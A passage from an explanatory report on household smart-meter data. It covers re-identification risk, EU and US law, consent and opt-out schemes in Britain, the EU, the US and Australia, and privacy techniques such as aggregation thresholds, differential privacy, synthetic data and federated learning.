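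There is good evidence that half-hourly data carries little risk of revealing brief activities. The half-hour average hides the use of a kettle, and even with much finer data, the newest disaggregation model makes many mistakes in homes outside its training data. A recipient of coded data also needs outside information to attach a name to it.

But much of home life lasts longer than half an hour, so a long record of half-hourly readings can show when a household usually gets up, when it goes on holiday and whether it has an electric car. The Irish study extracted personal characteristics from half-hourly data, and Cretu and colleagues linked households' records using even coarser hourly readings.

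Half-hourly data therefore hides single acts fairly well but hides routines poorly. A stranger can learn little from one day of coded readings, but a year of readings linked to an address is intrusive. The length of the record and what the recipient already knows affect the risk at least as much as the interval between readings. Technical protection can reduce the risk. For example, the experiments in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) used a home battery to add misleading appliance patterns. The evidence is weakest on occupancy, because the best-known tests used one-second data from a handful of homes.

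### When a reading is personal data in the EU

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data about living people. The EU's 2019 electricity market directive leaves the protection of meter data to the GDPR and lets each member state decide how to organise access to that data.

Meter readings from a home usually count as personal data. As Ochoa Jiménez explains, each meter has a unique number linked to the person responsible for the contract, and its readings help build a profile of the household that affects what that person pays. The EU's data protection authorities reached the same conclusion in 2011. The GDPR normally does not cover readings from a company's premises because it protects only people, although it could cover those of a self-employed person working from home.

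Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. Even grid data can make a person identifiable. If a transformer serves a single farmhouse, the transformer's load curve is practically the farmhouse's own.

### Pseudonymised data after EDPS v SRB

Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is harder to classify because one organisation can link the codes to names and another may not be able to. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the means of linking the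 codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

The Court ruled that pseudonymised data remains personal data for an organisation that can link it back to people. For a recipient, it is personal data only if that recipient has reasonable means of identifying them.

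The Court also ruled that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation collecting it at the time. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

Suppose a distribution operator sends a software company a year of half-hourly readings from 50,000 homes, with codes in place of names and addresses. The readings are still personal data for the operator, which needs a legal ground for sending them and has to tell customers who will receive them. If the software company has no other information about the homes and no realistic way to get it, the readings may not be personal data for the company. If the company also supplies electricity to some of the homes, it could compare its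 bills with the coded records, and the readings would probably be personal data.

Re-identification experiments are useful evidence in such a case because they show what the available technology can do. They cannot settle the case, because Cretu and colleagues' success rates do not show whether a particular company has any bills to compare with the meter data. A contract that forbids re-identification makes an attack less likely, but the company's actual access to other data still matters.

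### Lawful bases and the limit on reuse

Anyone who processes personal data under the GDPR needs at least one of six lawful bases:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's life
- a task in the public interest that the law assigns
- a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh

A supplier can use readings for billing without separate consent because its contract requires this. A distribution operator can often rely on its legal duties to run the grid. Training an AI model is more likely to depend on consent, a public task or legitimate interests. A company that claims a legitimate interest must show that it needs the data. The operator in the invented example above would have struggled to do so, because household readings did not improve its predictions of transformer failures.

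A rule requiring companies to share data does not always give them a lawful basis for doing so. In 2018 the Dutch energy regulator required distribution operators to give suppliers customer details, such as annual consumption and the end date of a contract, so that suppliers could prepare personalised offers for customers who had agreed. In January 2020 a tribunal annulled the requirement because national electricity law did not allow the regulator to create a legal obligation to process personal data. The operators then stopped sharing the details for this purpose. Privacy law blocked the sharing in this case, but legislators could remove the obstacle by putting a clear obligation in the electricity law.

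The GDPR also requires an organisation to collect personal data for a stated purpose and not to use it later in ways incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers how closely the purposes are linked, what customers would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them and what safeguards exist. Using meter readings to forecast demand on the same network is fairly close to the original purpose, unlike selling predictions about which households are unemployed. Fresh consent or a specific law can permit an otherwise incompatible use.

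Under the GDPR, reusing personal data for scientific research or statistics counts as compatible with the original purpose, provided that the organisation applies suitable safeguards. A university study of electricity demand fits this rule easily, but a company training a model to sell has a less certain claim to be doing scientific research.

### The Digital Omnibus proposals

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment to the GDPR would state that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation, such as a later recipient, could do so. In the example above, this would give the software company a firmer basis for treating the coded readings as non-personal.

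The package would also state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, limit the data they use and let anyone object without giving a reason. Data protection authorities already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model in some cases, so the amendment would mainly add certainty. The proposed definition of scientific research could matter more to energy companies, because it would include research with a commercial aim.

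In February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, opposed the new definition of personal data, arguing that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would weaken protection. The amendments have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both adopt them. For a project starting in late 2026, it is safer to plan under the existing GDPR and *EDPS v SRB*.

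### Naperville and the Dutch meter dispute

The leading US case on smart meters, *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), rests on the Constitution. In it, a federal appeals court took a more protective view than Hart, who believed in 1989 that American law gave households very little protection against monitoring of their power use. Naperville, Illinois, owned its electric utility and had installed smart meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. A group of residents objected that they could not refuse the meters.

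The court held that collecting these readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It rejected the argument that residents had voluntarily given up their privacy by buying electricity. But it found the search reasonable, because the city was collecting the data to modernise its grid and not to prosecute anyone. The judges added that their conclusion could change if the city collected readings at shorter intervals or gave police easier access to them.

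The judges accepted for the purposes of the appeal that 15-minute data could show when people were home and which appliances they used. They did not hear experimental evidence on how accurately the data could show this, and the studies above suggest that accuracy varies greatly between appliances. The ruling applies the Fourth Amendment, which restrains governments, so customers of a private utility have to rely mostly on other laws, many of them state laws, and on the utility's own policies.

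In the Netherlands, privacy objections stopped compulsory smart meters before a nationwide rollout began. A government bill would have required every household to accept a smart meter, with electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour. Anyone who refused would have risked a fine of up to EUR 17,000 or six months in prison. The consumer organisation Consumentenbond commissioned a legal study from Colette Cuijpers and Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg University. They concluded in 2008 that the bill violated the right to respect for private and family life and the home under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the government had not shown that such detailed compulsory readings were necessary.

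The lower house of the Dutch parliament had already passed the bill, but the Senate refused to accept it in April 2009. The government then made smart meters voluntary and restricted how often operators could collect readings without the customer's permission. Parliament approved the revised law in 2011, and the large-scale rollout began in 2015. The dispute delayed adoption by several years, but most households have since accepted a smart meter even though they can refuse one.

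## Obtaining customers' permission to use their data

An organization that holds household energy readings needs a lawful reason to share them with a company that wants them for a new purpose. That reason can be the customer's consent, the customer's failure to object (opt-out), or a law that allows sharing without giving the customer a choice. The rule a country picks largely determines how many homes the data covers, and which ones.

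### Consent, opt-out and access required by law

Under a consent rule, a company gets no data until the customer agrees to a stated use. Customers bear the privacy risk, so they are well placed to judge whether an offer is worth that risk. Consent can also protect the metering programme, as the Dutch dispute over compulsory meters showed. Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, argues that people will distrust smart meters if they cannot see who uses their data.

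Under an opt-out rule, the company gets the data unless the customer objects. This produces far more complete data than an opt-in rule, because most people keep the default. *Default Effects and Follow-on Behaviour* (Fowlie et al., 2021) provides good evidence of this from a trial of electricity prices in Sacramento, California. About 20% of households accepted an offer of time-varying prices, but more than 90% stayed on such prices when the utility enrolled them automatically. People may react differently to a request for data, but a gap that large is unlikely to disappear. The weakness of opt-out is that customers who do not object may not have agreed, since some will be indifferent and others will not have read the letter.

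Requiring access to customers' data by law suits tasks that fail without data from every home, such as billing or official statistics. It is also more honest than asking customers for consent they cannot refuse. A parliament can debate the purpose once, in public, instead of leaving millions of people to assess it alone. However, later governments could add new purposes, and customers would be unable to opt out.

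Asking for consent is most suitable when a company offers a household a personal service, while an opt-out system is most suitable when everyone benefits from nearly complete data. Training a forecasting model has elements of both cases, because the model may be a commercial product, but better forecasts also reduce the cost of running the grid, including for people who didn't share their data.

### One request under the EU's reference model

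The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1162* (2023) sets out how a customer lets a company see their meter data. Its core rules have applied since 5 January 2025. They describe a common procedure, called the reference model, and assign each task in it to a role:

- The final customer is the household or business that buys the electricity for its own use.
- The eligible party is a company that offers energy services, such as a supplier or an aggregator.
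- The permission administrator keeps a register of who may see the data from which meter.
- The metered data administrator stores the validated readings and sends them out.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. If a household wants an aggregator to schedule its car charging, the full procedure has 19 steps, which countries may combine or reorder. The table groups these steps into six stages.

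| Stage | Who sends the message | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the request | Aggregator to permission administrator | The data it needs, the purpose, how often it wants updates, and the date by which it must delete the data |
| Logging in | Household to permission administrator, which checks with an identity service | Login details, then the result of the check |
| Confirming | Household to permission administrator | The meter's identification number, the data and purpose, and how long the permission may last |
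| Checking | Permission administrator to metered data administrator, and back | Whether the request is acceptable; the household learns the reason for any refusal |
| Registering | Permission administrator to household and aggregator | A unique permission number and the time of its creation |
| Delivering | Metered data administrator to aggregator | Past readings, then new ones on the agreed schedule |

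The aggregator can prepare the request behind a "share my data" button, so the household does not have to enter technical details. Each reading comes with its start and end time, the amount of electricity, the direction of flow and a quality label, such as "measured" or "estimated". The label is useful for training a model, because a model trained on estimated values can learn patterns that come from the estimation method.

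Permission in this procedure is narrower than a lawful basis under the GDPR. It authorises access to data for a specific service under a contract between the customer and the company, and a supplier or aggregator can make it a condition of that contract. The company must still comply with the GDPR. For example, permission to use a household's readings to schedule car charging would probably not allow an aggregator to use them later to train a model for sale.

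The procedure applies to validated past readings. For near-real-time data, the customer asks the meter operator to turn on the feed and receives the credentials needed to read it. The customer then connects a device, and the reference model does not cover what that device does with the data. An energy app that reads the meter this way therefore need not appear in the permission register, although its data may be far more detailed than the validated readings.

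### How a permission ends

To withdraw a permission, the household logs in to the permission administrator's service and selects the permission from a list of its active and expired ones. The permission administrator informs the metered data administrator and the aggregator. The metered data administrator must stop sending data, and the aggregator must carry out its remaining duties under the GDPR. The household then receives confirmation.

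A permission can also end without any action by the household. When someone moves out, the party that records who occupies each metering point reports the change, and the permission administrator cancels every permission attached to that meter. Otherwise the aggregator could keep receiving readings from the next occupants. The aggregator can also end a permission when it no longer needs the data, and every permission has a maximum lifetime.

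Customers can withdraw permission, but a former supplier keeps access to the readings it needs for billing or balancing. The regulation requires the parties to act "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours or days. It also has no procedure for models already trained on the readings. Deleting a household's file does not change the model, and under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

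### What the national reports can show

Member states had until 5 July 2025 to report how they carry out the procedure. Each report must explain how the country performs every step, which steps it combines and in what order. The European associations of transmission and distribution operators collect and publish the reports.

These reports are weak evidence of compliance because each country describes its own arrangements and the regulation does not require figures on completed requests, refusals or waiting times. A country could report that it has appointed a permission administrator even if an aggregator there waits months for its first meter reading.

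The regulation standardises roles, steps and message content but lets member states choose the communication protocols and file formats, so smart-charging companies might have to rebuild their software for each country even if every country complied. A better test would have one company submit the same request in all 27 countries and record how many households finish the process and how soon the data arrives.

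### British rules for settlement data

Great Britain mixes consent, opt-out and compulsory access to customers' data, even for the same meter reading. Settlement compares the electricity each supplier bought for every half hour with what its customers used, and charges the supplier for any difference. Without half-hourly data, settlement relies on typical usage patterns, so a supplier gains little when its customers charge their cars at night.

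Suppliers once needed a household's opt-in consent to use its half-hourly readings for settlement. The energy regulator, Ofgem, decided to replace this requirement with a legal duty to process the readings unless the household opts out, according to WiredGov's *Decision for access to half-hourly electricity data for settlement* (2019). Households cannot opt out of having data on the electricity they export, for example from solar panels, processed for settlement. Ofgem's *Decision to modify electricity supply licence condition 47* (2022) put the policy into suppliers' licences but preserved the rights of existing smart-meter customers.

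| Customer | Existing smart-meter customers | Customers under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Daily readings by default; can opt in to half-hourly or opt out to monthly | Half-hourly by default; can opt out to daily |
| Very small business | Half-hourly by default; can opt out to monthly | Half-hourly, with no opt-out |

The new rules apply to customers who get a smart meter or choose a new contract or supplier after the rules take effect. The old rules still apply to someone who moves into a home and keeps the existing supply without choosing a contract. Several respondents warned that two sets of rights would confuse customers and cost suppliers money. Ofgem kept both because it wanted customers to come under the new rules through an active choice.

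Suppliers, but not outside developers, may also use the settlement data for forecasting and to develop products for broad groups of customers. A supplier can improve its demand forecasts without asking each household for permission, provided that it anonymises and aggregates the personal data as early as is reasonably practicable.

Ofgem estimated that half-hourly settlement would bring consumers net benefits of £1.6–4.5 billion by 2045. This estimate covers the whole reform, so it does not show how much an opt-out rule adds compared with requiring consent. Ofgem promised to review the data rules once it has evidence from the new system, and by March 2026 it was already considering changes to the licence condition, according to Energy UK's *Consumer Consent Solution* (2026). The share of households that opt out will be the most useful figure for that review.

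### The planned British consent service

For purposes other than settlement, a company that is neither the home's supplier nor its network operator needs the customer's "unambiguous consent" to collect readings through the national smart-meter system. Each company keeps its own records, and Citizens Advice says consumers have no way to find out who is using their data or why.

Ofgem wants a single online service where customers can grant, see and withdraw consent to the use of their data. In a call for input that opened in November 2023, it also presented the options of a set of principles, a voluntary industry code and no change, but 74% of respondents preferred the single service. Ofgem's *Consumer Consent Decision* (2025) gave responsibility for the service to the Retail Energy Code Company (RECCo), which manages the rules of the retail energy market.

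Ofgem's *Consumer Consent Solution Final Impact Assessment* (2026) estimated the costs and benefits for 2025–2033.

| Scenario | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | £345.9 million | £86.5 million | £4.00 |
| Worst case | £100.5 million | £101.3 million | £0.99 |
| Best case | £564.4 million | £78.7 million | £7.17 |

Ofgem gives the best-case ratio as 7.87, but its own figures yield 7.17. In the expected scenario, the service would lose money only if more than three-quarters of the benefits failed to appear.

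That margin is less certain than it looks because the benefits are hard to verify. Many of them come from other programmes, such as markets for flexible demand. Ofgem credited a share of their value to the consent service after talking to experts and project leaders. Ofgem also says both the expected and best cases use the lower end of the benefits range, which does not explain why the best case is 63% higher.

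The cost estimates have a similar problem. After companies objected that the draft estimate was too low, Ofgem raised industry's assumed share of the cost of half-hourly settlement from 11–17% to 15–22%. The higher share gives set-up costs of £14–20.6 million, but one table in the final assessment still shows £10.3–15.9 million, the range based on the old percentages.

The share of customers who consent matters most. When estimating industry's costs, Ofgem assumed that about 11% of customers would consent to uses beyond billing, in line with the use of Open Banking, the British system for sharing bank data, but it thought actual traffic would probably be considerably lower. Energy UK (2025), the suppliers' trade association, had criticised the draft for not testing low uptake enough.

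Energy UK opposes the current design. Its members would pay for much of the connection work, so it has an interest in a cheaper scheme, but some of its objections can be checked. Companies that are not suppliers or network operators would join voluntarily, so a customer's list of consents would be incomplete. Customers would have to prove their identity with a photograph, to the standard required for health records. The service would have to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 9 hours of downtime a year, compared with 44 hours under the 99.5% benchmark for Open Banking.

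The two organisations' accounts also differ on existing consents. Ofgem expected suppliers to record them in the service, while Energy UK said in March that the proposed design would leave them out. If Energy UK is right, the first version would not fulfil the service's original purpose of showing customers all the consents they have given.

The first version of the service was due in summer 2026, according to Enlit, an energy-industry news site, but FF News reports that the target is now March 2027. RECCo has hired two technology companies, Raidiam and PayPoint, to deliver the framework of rules and systems behind the service, according to PayPoint. Ofgem has scheduled a review for July 2028, about 16 months after the planned launch.

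A related project would give companies easier access to the readings themselves. SmartestEnergy's *Half-hourly metering data platform to launch* (2026) reported in July that the government had approved a repository of half-hourly data, which the settlement company Elexon would build and launch in the autumn. Collins-Daniel (2026), in *Smart energy data must put consumers first*, explains that outside companies could use aggregated data but would need the bill payer's consent to see an individual household's data. The charity she writes for, the Centre for Sustainable Energy, supports the repository but warns that its proposed governance includes no consumer groups.

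### The proposal for access without consent

Smart Energy Code Company's *MP234 Modification Report* (2026) describes a proposal by the company n3rgy to change the smart-meter rules so that organisations could collect readings for some uses without customers' consent. They would rely instead on a public task or a legitimate interest, two of the GDPR's other lawful bases. A council could then look for homes at risk of fuel poverty even if the residents had not answered its letters. A privacy committee would have to approve each application.

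The case for allowing access to customers' data without first asking their permission is strongest for public bodies, because the people who most need help may be the least likely to complete an online form. It is weaker when the legal basis is legitimate interests, which private firms could also use. Opponents named mortgage lenders and insurers as companies that customers would not expect to see their meter readings. Members of an industry working group warned that people might refuse smart meters if they could not prevent such access.

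In the first consultation, 11 of 13 respondents supported the change. Most of the respondents were companies and other organisations that might use the data, so this is weak evidence of public opinion. Citizens Advice opposed the change because customers would lose control. Smart Energy Code Company records that a second consultation closed on 10 March 2026 with nine responses, and that informal guidance from the privacy regulator led to a further review of the safeguards.

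In April 2026, DESNZ and Ofgem's *Joint open letter wider access to smart metering data* said that Ofgem would not rule on the proposal until the government had finished studying how to widen access to meter data. That study was due to end in May, and the consultation on the repository followed. The repository's rule that household data requires consent suggests that policy is moving away from n3rgy's approach, at least for commercial users.

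### Green Button in the United States

Utilities in the United States began offering Green Button in January 2012, after the White House challenged them to give customers their own usage data in a standard format. Customers can use Download My Data to save a file and share it themselves. They can also use Connect My Data to authorise a company once, and the utility then sends that company new readings automatically. Only Connect My Data is practical for a service that needs fresh data every day.

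No US federal law requires utilities to offer either version, so access depends on the state. In 2013, California's regulator ordered the state's three largest investor-owned utilities to send data automatically to companies that customers authorise. In Texas, meter data legally belongs to the customer, and the network companies share one access portal. In Canada, Ontario required electricity and gas utilities to provide both versions of Green Button by November 2023.

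The federal government has said that utilities had committed to offer Green Button to about 60 million homes and businesses. That figure counts customers who could use the tool, which is very different from the number who do. There is no single national cost to compare with Ofgem's estimate, because utilities build their own systems and each state's regulator decides which costs customers will pay.

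The American approach let willing utilities start without waiting for a national programme. But a company that wants customers in several states faces different rules, login pages and levels of reliability, much like a smart-charging company in the EU.

### Australia's Consumer Data Right

Australia's Consumer Data Right gives customers in several industries a legal right to share their data. It started with banking in 2020 and extended to energy in November 2022, when the three largest electricity retailers had to begin sharing data. Other retailers with more than 10,000 customers followed a year later.

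A customer tells an accredited company what data it may collect and for how long. The company sends the customer to the energy retailer, which checks their identity with a one-time password and asks them to authorise the transfer. The retailer obtains the meter readings from the national market operator and passes them to the company. A household's consent lasts for at most 12 months, so a company that wants data for longer has to ask again.

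Uptake may be low, as it was in Australian banking. In a 2024 review for the Australian Banking Association, Accenture found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. The industry had spent about A$1.5 billion on the scheme. The banks had an interest in stressing the cost, and energy customers may behave differently. Even so, Ofgem's 11% assumption is about 35 times the Australian figure.

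The Australian government had already paused the scheme's extension to further industries in 2023. In August 2024 it announced a reset to cut costs and simplify consent. Giving customers a legal right and a secure way to share their data was evidently not enough to get many of them to do so. Customers also need a service they want, and this will be true of the British scheme too.

### What people say about sharing energy data

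Researchers often use choice experiments to study customers' willingness to share data. Each participant chooses repeatedly between offers that differ in several ways, such as who receives the data and how much the customer saves. The researchers use these choices to calculate how much money would make up for a less attractive feature.

Richter and Pollitt used this method in *Which smart electricity service contracts will consumers accept?* (2018), with nearly 1,900 electricity customers in Great Britain. Participants were willing to pay for technical support, but they wanted significant compensation for sharing their usage data along with identifying information, and for letting a company monitor and control their appliances remotely. A company that offers a few pounds a year for detailed data may therefore attract mainly people who care little about privacy.

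Whether people accept data sharing also depends on its purpose and on who receives the data. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), Apthorpe and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults to rate how acceptable it was for smart-home devices, including power meters, to pass on information in 3,840 different ways. Ratings fell when the data would be used for advertising or a company would keep it indefinitely, and rose when the owner had given consent. The participants came from an online platform for paid tasks, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the average household.

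These studies are better at ranking offers than at predicting how many customers will share their data. Choosing a hypothetical contract takes seconds, while actually sharing data requires a login, a meter number and perhaps a photograph. The Australian banking figure shows how few people may complete a real process, even if they say in a survey that they would.

### Abandoned forms and uninformed consent

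Each extra screen in a consent process gives customers another chance to give up. If 15% give up at each of five screens, only 44% finish. California had this problem when companies that pay customers to reduce demand had to obtain a separate authorisation form from each customer. In 2017 the state's regulator approved an online click-through process to replace the form.

Making consent easier can also make it less meaningful. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. Its terms stated that users would give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. Few people are likely to read a long notice about meter data more carefully, although students joining a website are not typical energy customers.

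A short screen that states the purpose, the recipient and the end date, as the EU's reference model allows, is more useful than a complete legal notice. Researchers could test such a screen by asking customers a day later what they had agreed to. If most customers completed the form but answered wrongly, it would mean that they were clicking through without giving informed consent.

Under the British plans, the bill payer decides whether to share the data, although the readings describe everyone in the home. Energy UK points out that an abusive partner could use an essential service to control someone, and that the service's designers had not considered customers in this position. A household member who is not registered at the address could not give consent, which may exclude people who rely on relatives to manage their accounts online.

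### When the people who consent are unusual

Data collected with informed consent can still be misleading, because the people who agree to share may differ from those who do not. Ofgem expects that without a common consent service, sharing will remain concentrated among early adopters and people who already benefit from flexible tariffs, while people on lower incomes will share less. Early adopters are more likely to own electric cars, which raises their electricity consumption.

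Suppose 10% of homes consent to share their data and use an average of 12 kWh a day, while the other 90% average 9 kWh. The average across all homes is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.3 kWh. A model trained only on the consenting homes would estimate 12 kWh, which is 29% too high. Collecting data from a million homes of the same kind instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

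An opt-out rule would shrink the error in this example. If 10% of all homes opted out, all of them from the group that uses 9 kWh, the remaining homes would average 9.33 kWh. The model would then overestimate average use by less than 0.4%.

A developer who has to rely on consent can correct some of the bias by weighting, which means counting under-represented homes more heavily. Suppose homes with electric cars use 18 kWh a day and homes without them use 8 kWh. If 40% of consenting homes have an electric car, their average is 12 kWh. If only 10% of non-consenting homes have one, their average is 9 kWh. Across all homes, 13% have an electric car. Weighting the sample to match that share gives 0.13 × 18 + 0.87 × 8 = 9.3 kWh, the true average for all homes.

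The correction works only if consenting homes resemble other homes of the same type. Suppose homes without an electric car use 8 kWh if they consent but 7 kWh if they don't, perhaps because poorer households heat fewer rooms and are less likely to consent. The true average is then about 8.5 kWh, and the weighted estimate of 9.3 kWh is still almost 10% too high.

A distribution operator can detect such an error by comparing the model's total with the electricity that flowed through the local substation, after allowing for losses and business customers. It can then scale the forecast to match. Scaling does not correct the timing, so a model trained on data from homes with electric cars may still predict too much demand at night and too little at dinner time.

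## Analysing household data without exposing households

Forecasting models rely on patterns that many homes share, and several methods let analysts learn these patterns while hiding individual readings. These methods differ in whom they hide the readings from. Publishing only totals, for example, hides each household's readings from the public, but the utility that calculated the totals still holds every reading. The GDPR also covers that calculation, so a European utility needs a lawful basis for it even if it publishes only totals.

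### Aggregation thresholds

The simplest method is to add up the readings of a group of households and release only the total. Regulators usually set a minimum group size, because a total for one home would reveal that home's reading. Many also limit each customer's share of the total, since a total that comes mostly from one customer is a good estimate of that customer's use.

California's 15/15 rule combines the two limits. A group must contain at least 15 customers, and none may account for more than 15% of the total. Suppose 20 customers use 1,000 kWh in a month and one of them, a bakery, uses 180 kWh. The group is large enough but fails because the bakery's share is 18%. If the utility added a neighbouring group of 10 customers who together use 400 kWh, the bakery's share would fall to 180/1,400, or about 13%, and the utility could release the total for all 30.

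The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's energy regulator, adopted the rule in 1997 for a programme that let customers choose their electricity supplier. Later practice is more varied. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules to Provide Access to Energy Usage and Usage-Related Data* (2014) set limits that depend on the data and who receives it.

| Data | Recipient | Minimum number of customers | Largest share for one customer |
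|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly household totals by zip code | Public | 100 | No limit |
| Monthly business, farm or industrial totals by zip code | Public | 15 | 15% |
| Totals for a chosen group of homes, businesses or farms | Local governments | 15 | 20% |
| Totals for a chosen group of industrial customers | Local governments | 5 | 25% |
| Individual records with random numbers in place of names | Local governments | 100 | 10% |

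These numbers are judgements rather than calculated results. The CPUC acknowledged that there was no agreed best practice for how much aggregation is needed to prevent someone from linking data to a person.

Aggregation keeps totals exact but removes detail. Researchers told the CPUC that they needed hourly or 15-minute data to measure how households respond to new prices. A large rural zip code can also combine places with different climates, so its total is a poor guide to any of them.

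Aggregation fails to hide a household's use when someone can subtract one total from another. If 16 homes use 4,800 kWh and 15 of the same homes use 4,490 kWh, the sixteenth used 310 kWh, even though both groups meet a 15-home minimum. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned the CPUC about this, and the decision bars overlapping requests from the same requester. Two requesters who compared their totals could still do the subtraction.

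### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes such subtraction unreliable by adding random noise to every published result. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. Its definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single household. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

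P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. With ε = 1, including a household's data can make any result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a home was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result. This limit holds even if they already know every other home's readings, which aggregation alone cannot guarantee.

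The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to publish a total under this definition. Suppose a utility wants to publish electricity use for one half-hour with ε = 1.

1. It caps each home's reading at 5 kWh, so that adding or removing one home changes the total by at most 5 kWh.
2. It adds up the capped readings.
3. It divides the 5 kWh by ε to get the noise scale, b = 5 kWh.
4. It draws a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is e^(−|x|/b)/2b, and adds it to the total.

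The probability density of the added noise is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e for every 5 kWh away from it. One home can shift the true total by no more than 5 kWh, so it can change the likelihood of any published figure by at most a factor of e, the limit for ε = 1.

Differential privacy works much better for a city than for a street, because the standard deviation of the noise is √2 × 5, or about 7 kWh, whatever the size of the group. If 15 homes use 3 kWh between them, this is more than twice the true total, and the published total has a 27% chance of being negative. For 10,000 homes that use 2,000 kWh, it is only 0.35% of the total.

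The subtraction attack no longer works well, because the difference between two noisy totals has a standard deviation of 10 kWh, twice one home's maximum contribution. But an attacker who could repeat a request many times would average out the noise. Each release therefore uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. Under simple composition, the most basic accounting method, the total used is the sum of the ε values for all releases.

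If the utility publishes all 48 half-hours of a day with a total ε of 1, each half-hour gets an ε of 1/48. The noise scale rises to 5 × 48 = 240 kWh and the standard deviation to about 339 kWh, or 17% of the 10,000-home total. Errors that large would make the daily load curve of little use for scheduling power stations.

A daily cap can reduce the loss. If the utility limits each home to 60 kWh for the whole day instead of 5 kWh in each half-hour, removing one home changes the 48 totals by at most 60 kWh combined, so a noise scale of 60 kWh is enough. The standard deviation falls to about 85 kWh, or 4.2%. However, the utility must scale down the readings of homes that use more than 60 kWh, which makes the published totals slightly too low.

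Protecting households is harder when a utility publishes data over a long period. If each day's release has a privacy loss of ε = 1, the total reaches 365 after a year, and e^365 is so large that the guarantee means nothing for a household present throughout. The utility must publish less often, add more noise or guarantee privacy only for a single day's data. Differential privacy also protects only information that depends on one household's data. If the totals show that nearly everyone in a district heats with electricity, a stranger can infer that a particular resident probably does too, even if that resident's data was never included.

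### Synthetic households

A company may be able to test software on synthetic load curves instead of real ones. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025), a paper on how utilities can comply with California's privacy rules, describes synthetic data as readings for invented households that together keep the characteristics of real ones. Simple generators swap days between customers or shift their readings slightly in time. More advanced generators are neural networks trained on real data to produce new examples. One of these, Faraday, was trained on 300 million British smart-meter readings.

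Synthetic data protects households because its invented homes do not match real ones one-to-one, but this is not guaranteed. A generator can memorise an unusual home and reproduce a near copy of it. Researchers check for this by trying to tell whether a particular home was in the training data (a membership inference attack) and by trying to recover the home's details (a reconstruction attack).

Catarino, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Synthetic Smart Grid Data*, compared four generators of synthetic data using records from 1,117 homes in a London trial of variable electricity prices. The generators produced a row of 24 figures for each home, such as the share of its electricity that it used when prices were high, rather than a load curve. The researchers then trained software to pick out the homes most likely to respond to prices.

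The best software trained on real homes scored 67.5% on a version of the F1 measure that weights both groups of homes equally. The score was 88.2% with only synthetic homes, generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step. This is weak evidence that synthetic data improves predictions. The scores appear to come from training and testing within the same dataset, so the synthetic homes may have been easier to classify. The researchers also had no record of which homes were truly responsive and calculated the labels from the same figures the software used. A more convincing test would train the software on synthetic homes and test it on real ones.

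One generator distorted the data so much that the score fell to 50.7%, and Catarino and colleagues advise against using it to model peaks in demand. This matters to distribution operators because they have to size their transformers for those peaks. The diffusion model's data earned the highest score, but CTGAN, another generator, resisted reconstruction attacks best. Buyers of synthetic data therefore need test results for both usefulness and privacy.

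Developers can provide a privacy guarantee by training the synthetic data generator with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one home can influence the generator. The noise distorts rare patterns most, because they appear in only a few homes. A synthetic dataset with strong protection may therefore represent ordinary evenings well but miss the few homes with two electric cars.

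### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model on real readings without collecting them in one place. A central server sends the same starting model to many homes. A meter or small computer in each home trains it on that home's readings and returns the updated model. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to homes with more data, and sends out the result for another round of training.

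Suppose the model has only one adjustable number, the extra electricity a home uses for each degree of cold, which starts at 0.10 kWh. Training on Home A's 3,000 readings changes the number to 0.16, and training on Home B's 1,000 readings changes it to 0.04. The server receives these two values but not the readings themselves. It averages the values, weighted by the number of readings, to get (3,000 × 0.16 + 1,000 × 0.04) / 4,000 = 0.13, and both homes start the next round from there.

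Accuracy usually suffers because homes differ. Each home trains the model for several steps towards the parameter values that best fit its own data, and the average of those values is generally not the set that best fits the data from all homes. Researchers call this client drift.

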